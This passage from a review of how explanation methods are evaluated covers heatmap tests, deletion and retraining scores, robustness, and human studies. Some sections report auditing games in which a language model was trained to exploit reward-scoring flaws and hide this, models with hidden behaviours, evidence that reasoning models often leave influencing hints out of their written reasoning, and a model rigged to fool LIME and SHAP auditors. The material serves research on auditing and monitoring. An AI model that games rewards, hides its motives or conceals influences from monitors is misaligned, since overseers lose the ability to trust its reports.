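The maps clearly revealed only the background. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to a map of the background alone. A faithful map would not necessarily score 1, because the network could also use the animals.

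The result for wrong labels is weaker evidence about faithfulness. The maps for a mislabelled image and for the same image with its correct label had similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. But a network could use the same part of a dog whether it was trained to label that image "dog" or "bird", and a faithful map would then stay the same. Heatmaps may be unsuitable for finding labelling errors.

Looking at the maps was misleading for unfamiliar images. When Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, its gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the correlation between the two rankings of the pixels was about 0.001.

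Participants rejected three of the four faulty models because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They could not judge the model this way with the planted background, where the predictions could be right for the wrong reason. The hospital has the same problem when a classifier relies on a mark.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Unlike a tester who has planted a mark, a radiologist usually doesn't know where to look. In their 2022 study of bone-age X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues imitated the radiologist's position by using images without the hospital tag. They compared maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from networks that did not. If the maps are alike, the user can't tell from them that a network relies on the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three attribution methods, which is weak similarity by the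 study's own rule of thumb.

The maps from those three methods differed, but this alone doesn't reveal a shortcut, because two sound networks might also produce different maps. A hospital with one classifier also has no sound copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both conclusions could be true, because software may detect a consistent difference that a person looking at one map would miss.

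The study's 200 participants did only a little better after a warning about possible shortcuts. Only those who used TCAV then rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so the user has to suspect the shortcut before testing for it.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects a visible mark to compute attributions on images that contain it, and for the class it is thought to predict. A map of a film without the mark, or for another class, may show nothing. Because of the false alarms described earlier, the tester should also confirm the result by adding and removing the mark.

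### Known answers for language models

Researchers test interpretability tools for language models in the same way. Some benchmarks use a network with a known circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular computation. Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short human-written program into the weights of a small network built like a language model. The tester therefore knows what each component does, although these networks are far more neatly organized than trained ones.

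The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, also covers ordinary trained models. In one of its two parts, a tool has to find where a model stores a quantity needed for a task. The tester then replaces the stored value with one from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected under the task's rules. The best tool learned the location from labelled examples. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons.

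In other benchmarks, researchers train a behaviour into a model and investigators try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to hide this. Three of four teams uncovered the behaviour, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The successful teams could search the training data as well as use interpretability tools, so their success can't be credited to the tools alone.

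AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released in 2026, contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not help the agent find the behaviour. Tools that look inside the model were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model and collect its replies. A tool's good score when tested alone is therefore weak evidence that an investigator will succeed with it.

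### Do the results transfer?

The main objection to all these tests is that real models differ from artificial ones. A chest X-ray has no white boxes on a black background, and a real shortcut may be spread over the whole image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept that synthetic data may not capture this complexity and see their framework as a complement to evaluation in real applications. *AttributionLab* (2023), another fully synthetic benchmark, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive but defends them as a laboratory check before deployment.

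Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, although passing guarantees nothing. SMERF offers some support for this, since the methods' worst scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. They regard a SMERF score as roughly an optimistic upper bound on performance in more complicated settings.

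Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. Suppose a faithful method passes 95% of the time and an unfaithful one 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method is faithful by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies the odds that it is unfaithful by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

The argument assumes that the artificial case is easier and that the test is fair. A failure is weak evidence against a method if nobody confirmed that the network used the planted feature, or if the test and the method define importance differently, as in the 2026 test on tables. An artificial case can also be harder in some respects. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't assign any importance to a black mark, but it can to a white metal token on an X-ray.

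A hospital can narrow the gap by planting a mark in its own films and retraining a copy of its classifier on them. If a method misses a mark that the copy demonstrably uses, the hospital has good reason not to use that method to find marks of that kind. If the method finds the mark, it has passed the test on a model much like the real classifier. The original may still rely on something else, and the hospital can't learn what that is by retraining a copy.

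## Scores from perturbing the input

A tester can also score explanations of the hospital's original classifier, without planting a mark or retraining a copy. The tester usually alters the parts of an X-ray that the explanation ranks highest and records how much the classifier's output changes. A large change suggests the explanation is faithful. Robustness scores also come from perturbing the input, but they measure how much the explanation changes. Software can compute both kinds of score for almost any model, but a bad explanation can score well on either.

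### The deletion test

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a popular version of the test, which works as follows:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Record the model's output for the intact input.
3. Replace the highest-ranked remaining feature with a baseline value, such as plain grey for a pixel, and record the output again.
4. Repeat step 3 until every feature is at its baseline.
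5. Plot the outputs in order and compute the area under the curve.

If the explanation has found what the output depends on, the output drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. Take the model f = 3a + 2b + c, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Order of deletion | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7 |
| c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 5.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 11 |

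The insertion test instead starts from the baseline and adds features in order of importance, so a larger area is better. For this model, the order a, b, c gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6 and an area of 11, while the reverse order gives an area of 7, so the two tests agree.

Deletion and insertion scores can disagree when two features carry the same evidence. Suppose f = max(a, b) with a = b = 1, and the model ignores a third input, c. A map that ranks the inputs a, b, c has a deletion area of 1.5, while one that ranks them a, c, b has an area of 2.5, because the output stays at 1 until b is removed. Both maps have an insertion area of 2.5, since a alone brings the output to its full value. The scores differ because deletion tests whether the explanation has found all the evidence that can sustain the output, while insertion tests whether it has found enough to produce it.

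*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper maps score better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. It prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a blank one.

### Unfamiliar images

A half-blank X-ray is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. If the classifier's score drops, the missing pixels may have been important, or the classifier may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar images.

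Petsiuk and colleagues were aware of the problem. They point out that if the first pixels to appear on a plain canvas form an oval, the model may classify the image as a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they keep the plain grey, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings and "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But the pixels whose removal fools a classifier fastest are not necessarily the ones it relied on.

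*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph reduced a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because the input was unfamiliar.

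The test may not rank explanation methods fairly, because their deletions don't all make the image equally strange. One method may remove a compact patch and another a scatter of single pixels. The value used to replace the deleted pixels also matters. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, that faithfulness results often change when the tester adjusts the test's settings.

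### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to avoid the problem. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, then replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour, starting with the top-ranked pixels. The tester then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measures their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

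Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels on any of three large photograph collections. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Few hospitals could afford to run this experiment, which needed 540 modified training and test sets and five networks for each modification.

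ROAR also measures something different from the deletion test, because it tests newly trained networks rather than the one the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the hospital's classifier relies entirely on the mark, and the map correctly highlights it. ROAR removes the mark from every film and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs instead. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score even though it is faithful to the original classifier.

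Hooker and colleagues' check on artificial data shows the same difference. They made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested a ranking that wrongly put the other 12 first. Deleting features in this order without retraining quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, which they counted as a failure of the deletion test. When they retrained the model, its accuracy held until the 12 were gone. But all 16 features also contained a shared random disturbance, so the 12 were suppressors, like the bright corner of the X-ray, and the best linear model uses them to cancel the disturbance in the other four. Deleting them did damage the original model, but the retrained model could cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone.

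Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a good map leads the tester to remove exactly the pixels that show a bird, the network can still learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

A more serious problem is that a map can get a better ROAR score while losing information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example of two coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. An explanation method correctly names the coin that each model uses. Replacing its output with the fixed answer "the first coin" makes the explanation independent of the model but improves its ROAR score, because deleting the first coin always removes the information needed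 to predict the label.

They then tried something similar on real images by blurring the maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. Blurring seems to help because deleting solid patches removes more of an object than deleting scattered pixels. Deleting a random half of the pixels in each bird photograph left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting a randomly placed rectangle covering half the image left it with 28%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods appeared to remove whole objects, so some of those methods' success may come from the shape of their maps.

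Cai, Ardoin and colleagues defend the gradient methods in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026). ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so those with strongly negative values remain. These pixels count against the predicted class but may still belong to the object. For example, wing feathers might get a negative value for "kite" because they suggest an eagle more strongly, but a new network can still learn to recognise kites from them.

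Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top-ranked pixels and replace the rest. They adjust only the network's final layer instead of retraining the whole network. This is about 100 times faster and keeps the network closer to the original model. Integrated Gradients, which had done worse than random under ROAR, ranked first of three methods in this test on all three small image sets. On ImageNet, it did well with one network but barely better than random with another.

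They take the first result as support for the new test, since Integrated Gradients has the strongest theoretical basis of the three. This reasoning is circular if the test is meant to find out which method works. Their test also replaces pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give that method an advantage. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and found that doing so hardly separated the methods.

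### Robustness scores

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the robustness score that XAIHealth uses:

L(x) = max ‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ can be any other input within a small distance ε of x. If an input moves by 0.1 and its attributions change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.6), the explanation has moved by 0.5 and the ratio is 5. The score is the largest such ratio that the software can find, so a short search may miss the worst case.

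They found that small changes to an input could greatly change the explanation. In one example, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that it looked the same to a person. The network's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different. On handwritten digits, LIME was the least stable of the methods they tested.

An explanation can get a low score without being faithful to the model. The fixed lung-shaped glow has a numerator of zero, so it gets a perfect score of 0. Smoothing is a less obvious way to lower the score. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the ratio can't exceed G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of noise the method adds to the input. With G = 4, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the limit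 from 20 to 4. The explanation becomes more stable because it averages over a wider region, but it may then reflect less of the particular X-ray.

A high score can also result from the model itself. Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), and compare the inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), using the gradient as the explanation. The output is 1.01 for both, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because the output depends on x₁ at the first input and x₂ at the second. The explanations are about 1.41 apart and the inputs about 0.0141 apart, so the ratio is 100. A method that scored better would have to give the wrong gradient for one of the inputs. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove the converse, that models that are smooth around an input lend themselves to stable explanations.

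Experiments with transparent models also show that a less robust explanation method can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes models. LIME was the least robust, but its explanations were the closest to the models' true workings.

Whether instability is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a model needs to see its erratic dependencies, while someone who wants to learn about the disease needs an explanation limited to what the model uses consistently. They say no single value of their score is ideal and use it only to compare methods.

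### Fragile and manipulable explanations

An attacker can exploit this instability. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) describes changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but move the highlighted region without changing the predicted class. A reader who compared the maps from before and after such a change would think that the network had relied on a different part of the image.

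A dishonest developer can go further and build the model to deceive its auditors. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones, so the developer can train a detector to tell the two apart. The model then decides by race for real people's records but switches to a harmless decoy feature when the input looks artificial. As a result, LIME or SHAP reports that the decoy matters most.

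Computing perturbation scores also involves querying the model on artificial inputs, so the same attack can make them misleading. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, rebuilt the attack on ten models trained on credit and criminal justice data. They compared explanations that named the protected feature, such as race or sex, with explanations that named a decoy. One score, which measures how much the output changes when the tester alters the top feature, did not rank the true explanation above the decoy in three of the ten cases. Another, which measures the change when the tester alters the remaining features instead, failed in seven.

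In a sense these scores were right, because the rigged models do depend on the decoy when the input is artificial. But an auditor wants to know how the models treat real people.

### Testing the scores

The choice of score matters because different scores can rank the same explanation methods differently. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example in which three methods explain a digit classifier. The plain gradient was the most faithful of the three by one score and the least faithful by another. Shanklin and colleagues later proved that this kind of reversal is possible.

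Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined such disagreements with methods from psychological testing. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs with four attribution methods, using an edge detector as a control. They then scored the resulting maps on 10,000 test images. One score was the average drop in output over successive deletions. A large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a small drop is good when the least relevant are removed first, and they computed the score both ways. For another score, they removed individual pixels and correlated each drop in output with that pixel's attribution.

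Reversing the order of deletion reversed the ranking of the methods. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best methods, even though it doesn't use the network. It gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Changing the replacement colour also changed some rankings.

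Tomsett and colleagues next asked whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent than those of the real methods. Different scores also agreed poorly about the same maps. For SHAP, the correlation between the single-pixel score and the score for deleting the most relevant pixels first was 0.00.

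A valid score can still show low agreement between images, because an explanation method might really be better on frogs than on trucks, and the score would then rank it differently on the two. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses this check, calls for the same ranking on every image because that makes it easier to pick a method for future tasks, but this doesn't show that a score with consistent rankings is valid. The disagreement between scores that are all supposed to measure faithfulness is harder to explain without a flaw in the scores. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, so they present the results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

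Hedström and colleagues explain why testers cannot simply check whether a faithfulness score is correct. Testers can compare a prediction with its true label, but they usually have no true explanation of a neural network to compare an explanation with, so the explanation's error is unknown. Checking a score computed from that explanation would require the same missing information, so a score of 0.8 may mean that the explanation is good or that the score is wrong.

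The MetaQuantus framework tests whether a score is reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently, but not whether it is valid. It disturbs the image or the model, where the tester can observe the effect on the prediction, and checks that the score stays stable under minor disturbances and changes under severe ones. The later meta-evaluation of the scrambling tests uses the same checks. None of the ten scores tested did perfectly, and the best was Pixel-Flipping, an early relative of the deletion test. But a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a score that measured how blurry a map is might well stay stable under small disturbances and change when the network becomes random.

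Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, directly tested the validity of four well-known faithfulness scores by using models whose explanations they knew. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images, one with plain backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. A tree reaches its prediction by checking one pixel after another, so they took the pixels on that path as the true explanation, weighted by how useful each split was in training. A valid score should have rated this explanation perfect, but even the best was 30% off. They concluded that current scores are not reliable enough for real use.

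This is the most direct evidence against the scores, but the test has a weakness. Suppose the tree checks whether a pixel is white, and the pixel is black. The pixel is on the path, but replacing it with black changes nothing, so a perturbation score gives it no importance. The weights also describe the whole training set, while the scores measure effects on one image. Some of the 30% may therefore come from different definitions of importance. It is also unclear how far results from trees apply to neural networks. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues used simple models with known explanations and found that the results did not resemble those from more complex models.

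### Reviews, reporting cards and new scores

Researchers keep inventing scores faster than they validate them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collects machine-centred measures from 362 publications and sorts them into 41 groups of measures that work in similar ways. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 measures. The review also classifies the measures by the quality they are meant to capture: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency or efficiency. This helps testers see when two scores with different names do the same thing, but being listed in the catalogue does not show that a score works.

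*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that anyone who introduces a score publish a standard card with it. The card states which property the score should measure, what it assumes, how somebody could cheat and when it is known to fail. The sample card, for the deletion test, warns that a method could cheat by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, and advises against using the test alone. The sample is also confusing about which scores are good. It describes cheating as getting a "high" score, although a low area under the curve is the good result in Petsiuk and colleagues' definition, and the template has no field for which direction is better.

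Rawal and colleagues propose a score, AXE, that needs neither a true explanation nor artificial inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases that are most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those neighbours predict its output for the case being explained. If a lender's model decides by sex, applicants of the same sex get the same output, so an explanation that ranks sex highest scores well. AXE was higher for the true explanation than for the decoys in all ten rigged models. On the credit data, true explanations scored at least 0.99 and decoys at most 0.69.

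These conditions were favourable because a single feature decided every output. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If one hospital's films all have a mark and a distinctive scanner texture, the mark predicts the output equally well whether the classifier relies on the mark or the texture. In the scanner example, the brightness of the corner predicts nothing on its own, so AXE would penalise an explanation for correctly reporting that the model uses it. Like every other score, AXE adopts a definition of importance, and this is how it works without a known answer.

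A hospital can still get some use from these scores if it calibrates them. It could replace the suspected mark with texture from the surrounding film instead of a grey box, so that the altered X-ray looks ordinary. As with the scrambling tests, it should also score random maps and the output of an edge detector, and drop any score that doesn't rank them below the real methods. If it has already retrained a copy of its classifier on a planted mark, it can also check whether maps that highlight the mark get better scores.

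### Hint tests of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers often take this text as an explanation of the answer. Researchers test its faithfulness by perturbing the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. If 40 out of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25%. Some answers would have switched by chance, so careful testers correct for this.

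This test avoids much of the trouble with deletion. A prompt with a hint is still ordinary text, and the tester confirms that the hint changed the answer before judging the explanation.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased two models towards particular options, either by giving worked examples in which the right answer was always option A or by adding a remark that the user thought a certain option was right. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the largest drop came from the user's remark. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence and instead gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

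Models trained specifically to reason at length did better, but they still usually failed to mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on a harder set. Both models are well over a year old, so these percentages are not estimates for current models.

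Written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring when the rate is low. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so its reasoning may not mention the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that the reasoning almost always revealed hints that were too complicated for the model to use without working through them in writing. Monitors therefore have more reason to rely on written reasoning when the model needs it to do the task. However, a hint test covers only the influences that testers thought to plant.

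## Experiments with people

Unlike machine-centred tests, experiments with people can show whether readers misunderstand a faithful explanation, ignore it or trust it too much. But the results depend heavily on the task. An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may not help them notice the model's mistakes.

### What the experiments measure

| Measure | What participants do | What counts as a good result |
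|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Say what the model will output for a new input | The prediction matches the model's output, right or wrong |
| Spotting errors | Say whether the model's output is right | The judgement matches the true label |
| Decision quality | Make a decision with the model's help | The decision is correct |
| Appropriate reliance | Make the same decision, following or overruling the model | They follow right outputs and overrule wrong ones |
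| Trust or satisfaction | Fill in a questionnaire | A high rating |

Appropriate reliance has to be measured separately on correct and incorrect outputs, because a person who follows every output does perfectly on the correct ones and fails on all the incorrect ones.

Trust can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose radiologists read 100 X-rays with a classifier that answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and is right on 80 of them. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong output always gives the correct diagnosis. The numbers are invented:

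| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right outputs followed | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 84 | 80 |

With the heatmaps, the radiologists follow the classifier 88 times, compared with 76 without them. They gain four correct diagnoses where the classifier is right and lose eight where it is wrong, a net loss of four. Researchers who relied on a questionnaire about trust would count this as a success.

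The result also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it were right on 95 films out of 100 and the radiologists changed their behaviour by the same percentages, they would gain 4.75 correct diagnoses and lose 2. Researchers have to report how many wrong outputs their participants saw, because a result from a study with many errors may not hold for a model that makes few.

### Predicting the model

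Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one task, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, it used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In another version of the test, they saw an input with its output and explanation, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input.

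Hase and Bansal showed the new cases without explanations, because LIME displays an estimate of the model's output and would have given the answer away. They also balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. Otherwise, if a model was right 90% of the time, a student could score 90% by ignoring the model and giving the true answer.

LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. A method that compares each input with similar known cases raised accuracy on edited inputs by nearly 10 points, from about 63%. These were the only significant improvements among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain of about 2 to 20 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs.

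Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that the students always saw the examples without explanations first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. They instead assigned different people to each condition, recruiting 1,150 participants online. Participants saw images with the network's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new images without heatmaps. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without using the network.

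The usefulness score is the accuracy of participants who trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of those who trained without them. In one task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its outputs correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who had seen no maps, which gives a score of 1.34. The maps made without the network scored 0.95, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing a coloured picture.

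The heatmaps also helped people learn how a network distinguished two kinds of leaf, with the six methods scoring between 1.05 and 1.13. They did not help with a set of ordinary photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, where the plain gradient scored 1.00 and Grad-CAM 0.90. A heatmap doesn't show why a network mislabels an object when it focuses on the right one.

The husky result is encouraging for a hospital that worries about shortcuts, because participants had to work out for themselves that the background mattered. But snow behind a wolf is a large feature and easy to name. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations did not reliably reveal a blurred background, and people cannot learn a rule from maps that don't show it.

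An explanation can help people predict a model without being faithful to it. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, notes that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation that helps the reader find the correct answer will also help them predict the model, even if the explanation method uses no information about the model's internals. The benchmark reduces this problem by testing on questions that differ systematically from the examples.

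### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A radiologist using a classifier needs to decide whether to believe its output, but rarely needs to predict it, because it is already on the screen. Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in *HIVE*, with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation. Three came from networks designed to be interpretable, and the fourth was Grad-CAM.

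Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. In some conditions they chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Networks that are interpretable by design therefore need testing with people too. Colin and colleagues object that the study simplified some explanations to make the task easier, which may have hidden a real disadvantage of the complicated ones.

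*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) compared five heatmap methods with a simpler aid, the network's confidence in its top three predictions. The 139 participants saw a photograph, its true label and one of these aids, and judged whether the network's hidden prediction was right. Half of the predictions were wrong, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

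| Aid | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 42.1% | 60.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 74.8% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 78.1% | 55.8% |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.1% | 50.4% | 53.2% |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP was the best aid for questioning a model. Their results don't support this, because participants who saw SHAP maps rejected most predictions, whether right or wrong, and someone who rejected everything would catch every error. With Grad-CAM, participants tended to accept predictions, including 58% of the wrong ones.

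Confidence scores did best overall, as they had in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues. The set-up was artificial because participants knew the true label but not the network's prediction, whereas a radiologist knows the prediction and has to work out the true label.

### Making decisions with a model's help

Success at predicting a model's answers may not carry over to making decisions with the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, using judgements about the fat content of meals in photographs. In one experiment, participants predicted the AI system's answers. In another, they made the judgements themselves with its help. Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the decision task, and participants' trust and preferences did not predict how well they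 decided.

In a trial published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians from American hospitals written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see heatmaps as well.

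The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference between the biased model's effects with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant.

The biased models relied on irrelevant characteristics such as the patient's age, and their heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis. Such heatmaps correctly indicate that a model is biased, but this protects patients only if clinicians recognise it, and these clinicians mostly did not. They worked through short written cases, so the trial can't show how they would behave with their own patients or after training with the system.

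Reviews that combine many experiments have found similar results. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people made better decisions with an AI system's output and an explanation than with no help, but no better than with the output alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems made decisions together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of them alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

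The evidence on trust is more favourable. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Rong and colleagues (2024), which found that explanations increased trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a random one. Even a reliable increase in trust would not be a benefit in itself, because it could come from people following wrong outputs more often.

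### Empty explanations

An explanation may affect people through its presence rather than its content. In the 1978 experiment mentioned earlier, Langer and colleagues asked people who were about to use a copying machine to let someone else go first. For a request of five pages, 60% agreed with no reason given, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. If the reason was only that the person had to make copies, which everybody at a copying machine has to do, 93% agreed. For 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped: 24% agreed with no reason, 24% with the empty one and 42% with the real one.

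Researchers call such empty reasons placebic explanations, after the placebo in medicine. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, December 2025) describes an experiment that compared them with useful explanations. Its 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their state pension to receive the most money. One group practised without explanations. A second got placebic explanations, for instance that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money. A third got "actionable" explanations, for instance that this person would live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test without explanations.

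| | No explanations | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test error, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The group with actionable explanations did significantly better than the placebic group, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the assistant. Participants' satisfaction also had almost no relation to their test error. A satisfaction questionnaire would therefore not have shown which explanations taught people something.

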